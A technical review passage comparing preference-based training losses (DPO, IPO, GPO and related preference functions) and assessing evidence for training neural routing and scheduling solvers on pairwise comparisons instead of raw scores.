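This is REINFORCE with wins minus losses as the advantage. It needs no separate baseline because every win is another output's loss, so the advantages sum to zero. With the exponential function, Pan and colleagues' method is itself a policy gradient trained on ranks, although they present it as a substitute for conventional policy gradients.

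Three sets of tour lengths show what ranks change:

| Tour lengths | Score minus average | The same, divided by the standard deviation | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 7.800, 7.801, 7.802 | 0.001, 0, −0.001 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 7.80, 7.81, 8.20 | 0.137, 0.127, −0.263 | 0.73, 0.68, −1.41 | 2, 0, −2 |

In the second row, ranks restore the full size of an update that had almost vanished. Dividing by the standard deviation would do the same, so fixing shrinking advantages doesn't require comparisons. The third row shows an effect specific to ranks. The second tour is almost as good as the first, but it gets no credit because its one win and one loss cancel.

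With many samples, $(W_i - L_i)/N$ approaches the chance that output $i$ beats a random output from the current policy, minus the chance that it loses. The expected update is therefore $2\alpha$ times the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, counting ties as half a win. Because the opponent improves with every update and a policy always scores exactly 50% against itself, progress has to be measured in some other way, such as by tour length.

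The equivalence also changes the role of $\alpha$. In the method's derivation, $\alpha$ is the weight of an entropy bonus, which Pan and colleagues credit with encouraging exploration. With the exponential function, $\alpha$ only multiplies the gradient, as a learning rate does. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, cancel most of that effect. No term in the update rewards the policy for keeping its probability spread out, so any extra exploration must come from the ranks or the sampling. Pan and colleagues also suggest subtracting a margin $\gamma$ from $d$ for networks of limited capacity, but with this function the margin has no effect because it only adds a constant to the loss.

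Ranks keep one protection that the average-score baseline provides. If every sample is the same output, there are no wins or losses, so the policy doesn't change. This prevents an unlucky run of identical samples from reinforcing itself, which could happen in Williams's example without a baseline.

### Three actions with comparisons

The policy that got stuck on a plateau earlier gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Their scores were 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose training now uses only comparisons, with $\alpha = 1$. A beats 99% of the policy's samples and loses to none. B beats C as often as it loses to A. The expected gradient for each logit is again the action's probability times its advantage. For the exponential function, the advantage is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

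| Action | Scores | Comparisons, exponential | Comparisons, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00108 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| B | 0.00784 | 0 | −0.0096 |
| C | −0.00892 | −0.0099 | −0.0001 |

Training on either kind of comparison raises A's probability from the first step, whereas training on scores lowered it at first. With exact gradients and the same step size of 2/5, A overtakes B after about 180 steps with the exponential function and about 150 with Bradley-Terry, compared with 5,000 with scores. Part of this speedup comes from larger updates. Multiplying the scores by ten would reduce the 5,000 steps to about 500. The rest comes from no longer rewarding B for being much better than C.

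Both functions lead the policy to A, but through different updates. Bradley-Terry gives the comparison between A and B a weight of 0.99, because the policy ranks that pair wrongly, and the comparison between B and C a weight of only 0.01. Almost all the probability it moves therefore goes from B to A. The exponential function weights both comparisons equally, so it pushes C down as strongly as it pushes A up.

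The same mechanism works against A if its score is slightly wrong. Suppose A is still the best but is scored 0.89 instead of 1, just below B. The average score is then 0.8909 and A's advantage is −0.0009, so the gradient for its logit is −0.000009. With comparisons and the exponential function, A now loses to 98% of the samples and beats 1%, so its gradient is −0.0097, about a thousand times as large.

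That ratio overstates how much faster A disappears. Even with scores, A loses probability because B's logit is rising, and at the start the ratio of A to B falls only about three times as fast with comparisons. The difference grows once C has gone. When only two actions remain, the gradients for A's logit are

$$\text{scores: } \pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \text{comparisons: } \pm\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B).$$

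Comparisons replace the difference between two outputs' scores with plus or minus one. For a difference of 0.01, this makes the update 100 times as large, whether the difference is real or an error. Random errors largely cancel out if they favour each output equally often, but a consistent error, such as a reward model's slight bias towards longer answers, is amplified in full.

### Preferences that are nearly certain

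When the score is exact, the shorter tour wins every comparison. Such certainty causes a problem for the Bradley-Terry function, since it reaches a probability of 1 only at an infinite score difference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed this problem for language models. They placed several methods under one objective, called ΨPO:

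$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\; \tau' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(\tau \succ \tau' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the fixed policy that produced the outputs in the dataset, $p$ is the probability that people prefer the first output, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(\bar\Psi/\beta)$, where $\bar\Psi$ is the output's average $\Psi$. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry function, taking $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as DPO and as penalised reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model.

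This $\Psi$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising one from 50% to 91%. At 100% the value is infinite, so the KL penalty cannot outweigh it at any finite $\beta$, and the best policy gives the losing output zero probability.

Small datasets make this likely even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer and three people judge it, there is a 51% chance that all three prefer it, and the data then show a 100% preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model reduces the problem in practice, because training stops before its scores approach infinity. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes the problem to DPO's implied reward, which is unbounded and can dominate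 the KL term.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as ordinary KL-penalised training with a different reward, namely the output's win rate against the reference policy. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some force. For a dataset of winners and losers, the loss becomes

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid x)}.$$

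$h$ measures how much training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Once $h$ passes $1/(2\beta)$, the IPO gradient reverses and reduces it. If two outputs start out equally probable and the first always wins, DPO gives the first a probability of 100% at any $\beta$. IPO gives it 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$.

Each function also responds differently to disagreement among judges. For two outputs in a fixed dataset and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, training settles at these values of $h$:

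| Training formula | Judges split 80 to 20 | Judges unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 1.39 | No limit |
| Thurstone | 0.84 | No limit |
| Exponential | No limit | No limit |
| IPO | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With Bradley-Terry, $h$ stops at 1.39 because $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$, the observed share. With the exponential function, 80% of the updates favour one output, 20% favour the other, and all have the same weight. The net update therefore always favours the majority output, and $h$ never stops rising. Training with the exponential function can't capture how strong a preference is from a fixed pair, since a split of 51 to 49 would also drive $h$ to infinity, only more slowly.

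Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the contrast between DPO and IPO in small simulations. In one, the dataset contained three comparisons: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained softmax policies for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds per setting. DPO put all the probability on action a at every penalty strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting policy as the penalty increased. They also found that DPO drove an action's probability to zero if the action never won a comparison, which can easily happen to a good output that appears only once in a small dataset.

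A finite target has disadvantages too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the loser strongly enough. For example, if the loser starts out 100 times as probable as the winner and $\beta = 0.5$, the target for $h$ is 1, and the loser is still 37 times as probable when $h$ reaches it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, not how far each moves from the reference policy. With $\beta = 1$, a pair that starts at 10% each could meet the target by ending at 1.65% and 1%, with most of its original probability moved to outputs that no comparison covered.

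### A general family of losses

The update weight can also follow curves between a push that never ends and one that reverses past a target. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats each comparison as a classification problem: given two outputs, predict which one wins. Statisticians have designed many losses for such problems, and GPO can train a policy with any convex loss $\ell(z)$ that slopes downwards at zero. Here $z = \beta h$, and $-\ell'(z)$ serves as the update weight.

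| Loss | Formula | Weight at z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1-z)^2$ | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AdaBoost's exponential loss | $e^{-z}$ | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 | about 0 |
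| Linear (exponential preference function) | $-z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is another method for training language models on comparisons. Tang and colleagues scale $\beta$ so that IPO's target falls at $z = 1$. Their table does not include the linear loss, though this loss fits the same formula. The linear loss comes from taking the logarithm of the exponential preference function, which leaves a straight line and therefore a constant weight. It is easy to confuse with the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a classic classification algorithm, whose weight fades on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

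The columns for positive $z$ show what happens after the policy has learned a pair. The logistic, AdaBoost and Savage losses keep increasing $z$, but with ever smaller updates. The updates stop with the hinge and truncated quadratic losses and reverse with the squared loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that losses whose updates stop or reverse hold the policy closer to the reference at a given $\beta$. The column for $z = -2$ matters when labels are wrong, because a mislabelled comparison can resemble a serious mistake by the policy. AdaBoost's loss gives such a pair a very large weight. The Savage loss gives it less weight than a pair at $z = 0$, which helps explain its reputation for resisting outliers.

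Near the starting policy, where $h$ is small, a Taylor expansion separates the two effects of a smooth loss:

$$\ell(\beta h) \approx \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2.$$

The linear term favours winners over losers. The squared term pulls the policy back towards the reference, and $|\ell''(0)/\ell'(0)|$ measures its relative strength. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, needs twice the $\beta$ to keep the policy equally close to the reference at first. The linear loss, which corresponds to the exponential preference function, has a ratio of zero and does not restrain the policy at any distance from the reference.

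Choosing a loss also means choosing how to fit a reward model. Tang and colleagues prove that, at the global optimum, training the policy directly gives the same result as fitting a reward model with that loss and then running KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The logistic loss recovers the true scores up to a constant if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry function. The squared loss recovers win rates against the dataset, whatever function the preferences follow. The proof assumes that training reaches this optimum and does not cover how it gets there.

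### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Pan and colleagues cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' analysis of near-certain preferences but draw the opposite practical conclusion. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to stop updates from continuing indefinitely. Pan and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone weights vanish as the score difference grows, and they choose the exponential function because it sustains the updates. Both choices can be reasonable, because the two groups have different goals and get their comparisons from different sources.

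A language model usually starts training with a policy worth preserving, and its comparisons often come from a fixed dataset. A routing policy starts from random parameters, so it has no reason to stay close to its starting point, and ideally it would put all its probability on the shortest tour. It also samples new tours at every step, which changes the effect of the exponential function.

With a fixed pair, the linear loss has no minimum. In a tabular softmax policy, every step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, however rare the loser has become. The loss falls fastest by making losers extremely unlikely, and the freed probability may go to outputs that nobody has compared. When pairs are freshly sampled from the policy, the loser must be sampled before training can lower its probability again. For two outputs with probabilities $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the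 expected gradient is $\pi_w \pi_l$, which is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.001 when the winner has 99.9%. Each pair still has a weight of 1, but few pairs contain both outputs. An untested output that gains probability is also more likely to appear in the next comparison.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, provide the link between IPO and the exponential function. Expanding IPO's square, dropping constants and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

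$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)} + \beta h^2.$$

The first term is the exponential function's loss with $\alpha = 1$, so Pan and colleagues' version is IPO without the squared penalty. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with fresh pairs, the expected IPO gradient points in the same direction as a policy gradient on the win rate against the current policy, with a KL penalty. Removing the penalty leaves the policy gradient on wins minus losses derived above. So although the exponential function is unbounded, with fresh pairs it maximises the same bounded quantity as IPO, the win rate.

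The effect of the squared penalty also depends on where the pairs come from. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of the KL divergence when the outputs come from the current policy. With fixed pairs, it restrains the policy only on outputs in the dataset. They also construct an example in which the penalty has local minima far from the reference policy, so reducing it need not reduce the KL divergence. In a summarisation task, they found that the penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but less reliably once it had moved away.

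Fresh sampling also changes the reward, because a win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose an opponent almost always chooses C, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 for A, B and C. Counting ties as half a win, A beats it 99.5% of the time and B 98.5%, a difference of one percentage point. Against the policy that almost always chooses B, A wins 99.5% of the time and B 50%. A fixed dataset of poor outputs can therefore give the best and second-best outputs almost the same reward, whereas fresh pairs compare outputs against stronger opponents as the policy improves. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for IPO by writing the optimal policy as a function of the preferences, the sampling policy and the reference policy.

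With fresh pairs, DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry preference function, still has a different objective from IPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two outputs, the policy IPO converges to is not a stationary point of DPO with fresh pairs unless people are evenly split between the outputs. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry function, the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training remains a stationary point of DPO. Changing the preference function can therefore change which policy training reaches, as well as how quickly it does so.

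None of these functions removes the plateau for an output that the policy almost never samples. If the best output has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 100 samples will miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000. A steeper preference function can make better use of a good output once the policy has sampled it, but it can't make that first sample more likely.

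## Comparisons instead of scores in routing and scheduling

The theorems cover policies much simpler than neural networks, so only experiments can show whether real training stalls and whether comparisons help. Routing and scheduling suit these experiments because a program can score any solution exactly.

### Solvers that build a solution step by step

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Capacitated vehicle routing adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on each vehicle's load, so a solution is a set of routes. In flexible flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same stages in order, each stage has several machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

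Conventional programs already solve these problems well. Concorde finds optimal tours, and HGS, a genetic search program, finds very good vehicle routes. Researchers use their solutions as references for the optimality gap. The appeal of neural solvers is their speed. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Concorde took 1.2 hours to solve 10,000 maps of 100 cities, while a neural solver took about a minute, although on different hardware.

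Many neural solvers build on the attention model, which turns each city into a vector and chooses the next city from a softmax over the unvisited ones. POMO builds one solution from each possible first city, so a map of 100 cities yields 100 tours. It trains with REINFORCE and uses the average score of those tours as the baseline.

### Shrinking advantages and the proposed remedy

Pan and colleagues blame shrinking advantages for the slow progress of REINFORCE. They plotted the advantages of solutions sampled from trained policies and found that most were close to zero with REINFORCE, whereas comparisons clearly separated better solutions from worse ones.

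The plots show that advantages shrink, but they don't show that this makes learning fade. The Adam optimiser, which routing solvers commonly use, largely cancels uniform shrinkage, but it can't correct an imbalance between maps. If tours differ by 0.2 on one map and by 0.002 on another, the first map has about 100 times as much influence on the update. Comparisons give both maps similar influence.

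The training procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems (64 in the POMO runs).
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from the current policy and score them exactly.
3. Compare every pair of solutions to the same problem and record which is better. Ties contribute nothing.
4. Raise the log-probability of each winner and lower that of each loser in proportion to the pair's update weight, averaged over all pairs.
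5. Optionally, in a final phase of about 5% of training, improve each sampled solution with a brief local search and add the result to the set before comparing.

With 100 tours, each map gives up to 4,950 comparisons. The labels come from exact scores, so they never contradict one another the way human judgments can when judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Results against REINFORCE

Pan and colleagues trained several existing networks with both methods. Besides the attention model and POMO, they used Sym-NCO, which exploits symmetries of the map, and Pointerformer, which needs less memory on large maps. The table shows the average optimality gap on problems with 100 cities or customers, without the final local search phase.

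| Network | TSP, REINFORCE | TSP, comparisons | Vehicle routing, REINFORCE | Vehicle routing, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 3.40% | 2.86% | 7.69% | 6.82% |
| Sym-NCO | 0.39% | 0.28% | 2.07% | 1.88% |
| POMO | 0.15% | 0.07% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| Pointerformer | 0.15% | 0.06% | – | – |

If the best tour were 1,000 km long, POMO's tours would be on average 0.7 km longer than the best, down from 1.5 km. The gains in scheduling were smaller. With MatNet, a network designed for such problems, the time needed to finish 100 jobs fell from 91.5 to 91.1 units.

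The reduction in training time was larger. On 100-city tours, POMO trained on comparisons reached an average length of 7.785 at epoch 400, while REINFORCE needed up to 1,600 epochs to match it. At about nine minutes an epoch, that is 60 hours against 240. In shorter runs with POMO and Sym-NCO, 80 epochs of comparisons did about as well as 200 of REINFORCE. Comparisons also helped on clustered cities, which the policy had not seen in training, where POMO's gap fell from 2.09% to 1.12%.

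Comparisons did slightly worse in a few cases. With the attention model and 20 nodes, the gap rose from 0.28% to 0.33% on tours and from 4.40% to 4.60% on vehicle routing. Results were mixed for DIMES, a solver for large maps that estimates which links belong in a good tour; a separate procedure then builds the tour. On 1,000 cities, comparisons reduced its gap from 14.96% to 13.39% when the procedure followed the best-rated links, but raised it from 5.10% to 5.23% when the procedure was a tree search. A strong search can repair many mistakes in the estimates, so better training may matter less with tree search.

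Differences of 0.05 or 0.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the published results don't include the spread across training runs. The tuning may also have favoured comparisons. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$ for each combination of problem and network and also chose among preference functions, but mostly kept the solvers' original settings for everything else. Still, all the networks improved at 100 nodes, so a real benefit is likely at that size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) independently re-ran the method in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. It did slightly better than POMO on a related 100-node problem, but when they applied the policies to 500 nodes without retraining, its gap was 56%, compared with 20% for POMO.

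One measurement that bears on why comparisons help is ranking consistency, which is how often the policy gives the better of two solutions the higher probability. Pan and colleagues found it higher with comparisons, and higher again after the local search phase. Ranking consistency is close to what the comparison loss directly trains, so it would probably rise even if the tours hardly improved.

They also found higher entropy early in training. This is consistent with wider exploration, but it doesn't test their diagnosis, which concerns the later stages. The entropy bonus in their derivation can't explain the higher entropy in every case, because the bonus disappears with the exponential function.

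### Whether normalised scores would do as well

Dividing by the standard deviation also stops advantages from shrinking. Pointerformer already normalises its rewards, yet its gap on 100-city tours fell by 60% with comparisons, slightly more than POMO's, so something other than the overall scale seems to matter. Ranks may help by limiting the influence of an unusually bad tour, which can dominate a normalised update. The tuning of $\alpha$ may also explain the gain. Running POMO with normalised scores and the same tuning effort would help to separate these explanations.

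In the closest published test, *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026) trained the attention model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language model training that normalises advantages within each group of samples and limits the size of each policy change. After about 312,000 updates, GRPO's average tour length on 100 cities was 8.20, compared with 8.07 for POMO. On vehicle routing, the figures were 16.78 and 16.51.

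Normalising brought no advantage in this experiment, but the experiment provides little evidence about late stagnation. Both tour lengths are well above the 7.785 that POMO reached in the longer runs by Pan and colleagues, so these policies had probably not reached the stage at which tours become almost equal. GRPO also used each batch for about eight updates, began with more random sampling than POMO and trained on only an eighth as many maps. Sepúlveda and Ruz ran each setting with only two random seeds.

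They also tried P3O, which updates the policy on pairs of solutions but keeps the size of the score difference. After 100 epochs it was slightly better than POMO on 100-city tours (8.41 against 8.48) and clearly worse on vehicle routing (18.47 against 16.91), despite making about eight times as many updates. Pairing solutions is therefore not enough for a reliable gain. Discarding the size of the difference may be what helps, but P3O also drew only two solutions per map, so it had far fewer pairs to learn from.

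Sepúlveda and Ruz had a more severe failure with REINFORCE using a rollout baseline, which scores each tour against one built by a frozen copy of the policy. The average tour length fell from 52 to 9.8 in the first epoch. Once the frozen copy fully took over as the baseline, the length returned to about 52, roughly that of a random policy, and stayed there for the rest of the 800-epoch run. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a poor policy produces a poor baseline, which makes the next updates worse.

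Training with REINFORCE does not always collapse. POMO trained steadily on the same maps, and in experiments by Pan and colleagues, the attention model reached a gap of 3.40% using REINFORCE with a baseline from an earlier copy of the policy. Shrinking advantages can't explain the collapse, because the policy was still far from good when it happened.

### Training on solutions improved by local search

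A local search makes small changes to a finished solution and keeps those that improve it. For tours, Pan and colleagues used 2-opt, which removes two links and reconnects the tour with the section between them reversed. If the new tour is shorter, the policy learns to prefer it. Adding such tours in the final training phase reduced POMO's gap from 0.07% to 0.03% on 100-city tours. A similar procedure for vehicle routes reduced the gap from 1.37% to 1.19%. The policy uses no local search after training, so new maps take no longer to solve.

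Pan and colleagues argue that REINFORCE is poorly suited to this phase because local search often improves the score only slightly. REINFORCE also assumes that its samples come from the current policy, but the improved tours come from local search. Pan and colleagues do not report running REINFORCE on the same improved tours, so the gain could come mainly from comparisons, which can use such tours without a correction, or mainly from the tours themselves.

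*Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Its solver uses Mamba, a network that needs less memory than a transformer on long inputs. The solver first learns to imitate 100,000 solutions from a strong conventional program, then trains with DPO on batches of comparisons periodically refreshed from the current policy. In about 30% of the pairs, local search produced the winner by improving the loser.

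Xu and colleagues report that the training signal from comparisons also weakens during training, which seems to contradict the case for using them. As the policy's solutions become alike, the two tours in a pair differ in length by only 0.22% on average, and they say the gradients vanish as a result. But the formula uses the lengths only to decide which tour wins, so a small difference need not make the gradients vanish. A more plausible problem is that two almost equal tours contain little information about how to build a much better one.

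Local search raised the average difference to 1.87%, and the gap on 1,000-city tours fell from 9.55% to 4.84%. When all the pairs came from local search, the average difference grew to 3.04%, but the gap was larger, at 5.37%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the training data.

They also varied the training method and the network on 1,000-city tours. Every run in this table began with the imitation stage.

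| Training method | Network | Local search in training | Gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Transformer | No | 9.73% | 38.7 hours |
| DPO | Mamba | No | 9.55% | 9.5 hours |
| DPO | Transformer | Yes | 5.47% | 14.6 hours |
| PPO | Mamba | Yes | 4.88% | 34.5 hours |
| DPO | Mamba | Yes | 4.84% | 10.2 hours |

Local search appears to be the main cause of the fall from 9.73% to 4.88% under PPO, which Xu and colleagues credit to Mamba. Those two runs differ in local search as well as in the use of Mamba. Across all the results, both runs without local search ended near 9.6%, and all three with it ended below 5.5%, whichever method and network they used.

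On the same network, PPO finished within 0.04 percentage points of DPO. At least in this experiment, comparisons saved time without producing a noticeably better policy. Much of the saving comes from preparing solutions in large batches instead of sampling new ones for every update. A comparison loss without a reference policy, which is closer to the method of Pan and colleagues, gave a gap of 5.31%.

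Comparisons helped more than good examples alone. When the policy only imitated the improved tours, its gap was 7.42%. Imitation raises the probability of a good tour, while a comparison also lowers the probability of the worse tour the policy had produced.

### Stuck or only slow

The training curves show that ordinary REINFORCE training kept improving the policy for about 1,200 epochs after epoch 400, so it was slow at that point rather than stuck at a local optimum.

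Pan and colleagues observe that more standard training after convergence brings no improvement, with either comparisons or REINFORCE. Comparisons therefore delay the stall or move it to a better policy, but don't remove it. Local search then improved the policy further, so the network could represent a better one, but this doesn't show whether training had stalled at a local optimum or on a plateau.

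A more direct test would switch a REINFORCE policy that has stopped improving to comparisons and keep training a copy on scores as the control. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, came close to this test on problems with harder constraints. In one of them, the vehicle must reach each city within a time window, and an early choice can make a later deadline impossible to meet. Solvers usually train on the tour length plus a penalty for each violation, and the penalty's size needs careful tuning.

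UCPO replaces the penalised score with a ranking. A solution that meets every constraint ranks above one that doesn't, and shorter valid solutions rank above longer ones. UCPO uses a penalised score only to rank invalid solutions, so the penalty matters much less. In tests on 50-city maps, raising its weight from 0.5 to 2 changed the share of unsolved maps by at most about half a percentage point.

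Fang and colleagues started from POMO policies that others had trained for 10,000 epochs. Further ordinary training improved these policies little, but 100 epochs of UCPO clearly improved them. On the easiest 50-city maps, POMO already met every time window, so only the tour length could improve. UCPO training of up to 500 epochs reduced the gap on these maps from 3.15% to 1.30%. The policies had therefore stopped improving under their old training signal even though training could still find better ones.

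This result still doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons. UCPO changes the objective by removing most of the penalty. It also compares only the best solution with each of the others and gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality. Any of these changes might have restarted progress.

The hardest maps, with 100 cities and tight time windows, provide the best evidence of a policy that can't recover. The original POMO policy found no valid tour for any of the 10,000 test maps, either before or after fine-tuning with UCPO. The same network trained with UCPO from random parameters failed on only 0.87%. The starting point clearly mattered, but fine-tuning ran for at most 500 epochs and training from scratch took much longer, so the fine-tuned policy may have been on a plateau that more training would have crossed.

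The gaps can mislead in such cases because Fang and colleagues average them only over the instances a method solved. In a shipping problem that limits how heavily loaded a vessel may enter each port, POMO solved about 15 of the 10,000 instances in the hardest 100-port set, with an average gap of 1.21%. UCPO, trained from scratch, solved all but one, with an average gap of 8.06%.

The UCPO experiments also show how sampling alone can prevent learning. When none of the sampled tours is valid, UCPO compares the least bad one with the rest. Without this comparison, 50-city policies trained from random parameters never found a valid tour, because the rest of the loss produces no update until at least one sample is valid. These policies stayed poor because they had no useful signal to follow, not because they had reached a local optimum of the intended objective. With the comparison, policies failed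 on only 0.08% of the medium maps and 1.61% of the hard ones.

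## Which preference function works in routing and scheduling

Pan and colleagues tried several preference functions and concluded that Bradley-Terry works better on small problems, while the exponential function works better on large or hard ones because it keeps the policy from settling on poor local optima. They suggest that overfitting is a greater risk on small problems, and that a more cautious function can reduce it.

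### Evidence for an effect of problem size

The paper directly compares preference functions only in a plot of training on 100-city tours, where Bradley-Terry does better than Thurstone, Plackett-Luce and the exponential function. This supports the first half of the claim if 100 cities counts as small. The paper has no such plot for a larger or harder problem, so the other evidence is which functions were chosen for its main experiments.

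| Problem | Network | Size | Function | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours | Attention model, POMO, Sym-NCO, Pointerformer | Up to 100 cities | Bradley-Terry | 0.05 |
| Tours | DIMES | 500 to 10,000 cities | Exponential | 2 |
| Vehicle routing | Attention model | Up to 100 customers | Bradley-Terry | 0.03 |
| Vehicle routing | POMO, Sym-NCO | Up to 100 customers | Exponential | 0.03 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | MatNet | 20 to 100 jobs | Exponential | 1 to 1.5 |

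Problem size alone doesn't explain these choices. Scheduling uses the exponential function even with 20 jobs, and vehicle routing uses both functions at the same sizes, depending on the network. Each network keeps the same function as its problem grows. Both the function and the network change between 100-city and 500-city tours, so it's impossible to tell whether the function mattered without a Bradley-Terry run on the large tours.

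"Hard" might include vehicle routing and scheduling, but the attention model would still be an exception. The choices of preference function probably reflect whichever performed best in tuning, perhaps by small margins. Pan and colleagues advise trying the exponential function when Bradley-Terry underperforms on a new problem, which is sensible but doesn't help predict when Bradley-Terry will underperform.

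The two explanations are also doubtful. Routing solvers usually train on freshly generated random maps, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. If the local-optima explanation is right, a policy that has stalled under Bradley-Terry should improve again after switching to the exponential function, but Pan and colleagues report no such test. In the three-action example earlier, both functions got the policy off the plateau, and Bradley-Terry was slightly faster.

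### Solution length as a simpler explanation

A size effect could arise without any local optima. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its steps, so the difference between two solutions tends to grow with their length. If the winner is 5% more probable than the loser at every step and $\alpha$ is 0.05, $d$ is 0.24 for 100 steps and 2.4 for 1,000 steps. The Bradley-Terry update weight falls from 0.44 to 0.08, while the exponential function's weight stays at 1.

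A network trained with Bradley-Terry would therefore learn less from correctly ranked pairs on larger maps, as Pan and colleagues' claim implies. But reducing $\alpha$ to 0.005 would restore the weight to 0.44 without changing the function. Dividing each log-probability by the number of steps, which Pan and colleagues suggest for problems whose solutions vary in length, would have a similar effect. A fair test would compare both functions on the same network at several map sizes and retune $\alpha$ each time.

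Pan and colleagues also report that scheduling benefits from values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. With the exponential function, $\alpha$ acts only as a learning rate, so this result is weak evidence of how much exploration scheduling needs.

### Comparing each solution with the best one

All these functions ignore how much better the winner is. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses this information and also changes which solutions it compares. The paper tests the method mainly on job-shop scheduling, in which each job must visit the machines in its own prescribed order.

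For each scheduling problem, BOPO samples 255 solutions and adds one built by always taking the most probable next step. It sorts all 256 by quality, keeps 16 at evenly spaced ranks, and compares the best with each of the other 15. Liao and colleagues argue that this concentrates learning on the best solution, the only one the user wants.

With four solutions and the exponential preference function, comparing all pairs gives advantages of 3, 1, −1 and −3, from best to worst. Comparing only with the best gives 3, −1, −1 and −1, so training pushes a good second-best solution down as hard as the worst one.

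BOPO's loss is a modified Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{g(\tau_l)}{g(\tau_w)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x)}{|\tau_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)}{|\tau_l|}\right]\right).$$

Here $g$ is the cost, such as tour length or finishing time, and $|\tau|$ is the number of steps. The cost ratio gives slightly more weight to pairs with larger cost differences. If the average log-probabilities are equal, a loser whose cost is 1% higher than the winner's has an update weight of 0.505, and one whose cost is 10% higher has a weight of 0.55. A tenfold increase in the cost difference therefore strengthens the update by only 9%.

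Averaging over steps has a larger effect. A problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines takes 225 steps. Even if the winner is 77,000 times as probable as the loser, the average difference in log-probability per step is only 0.05, and with a cost ratio near 1 the weight is 0.49. As with Pan and colleagues' small $\alpha$, Bradley-Terry then behaves almost like the exponential function at half strength. It is therefore hard to predict how a preference function will affect training without knowing the scale of its input.

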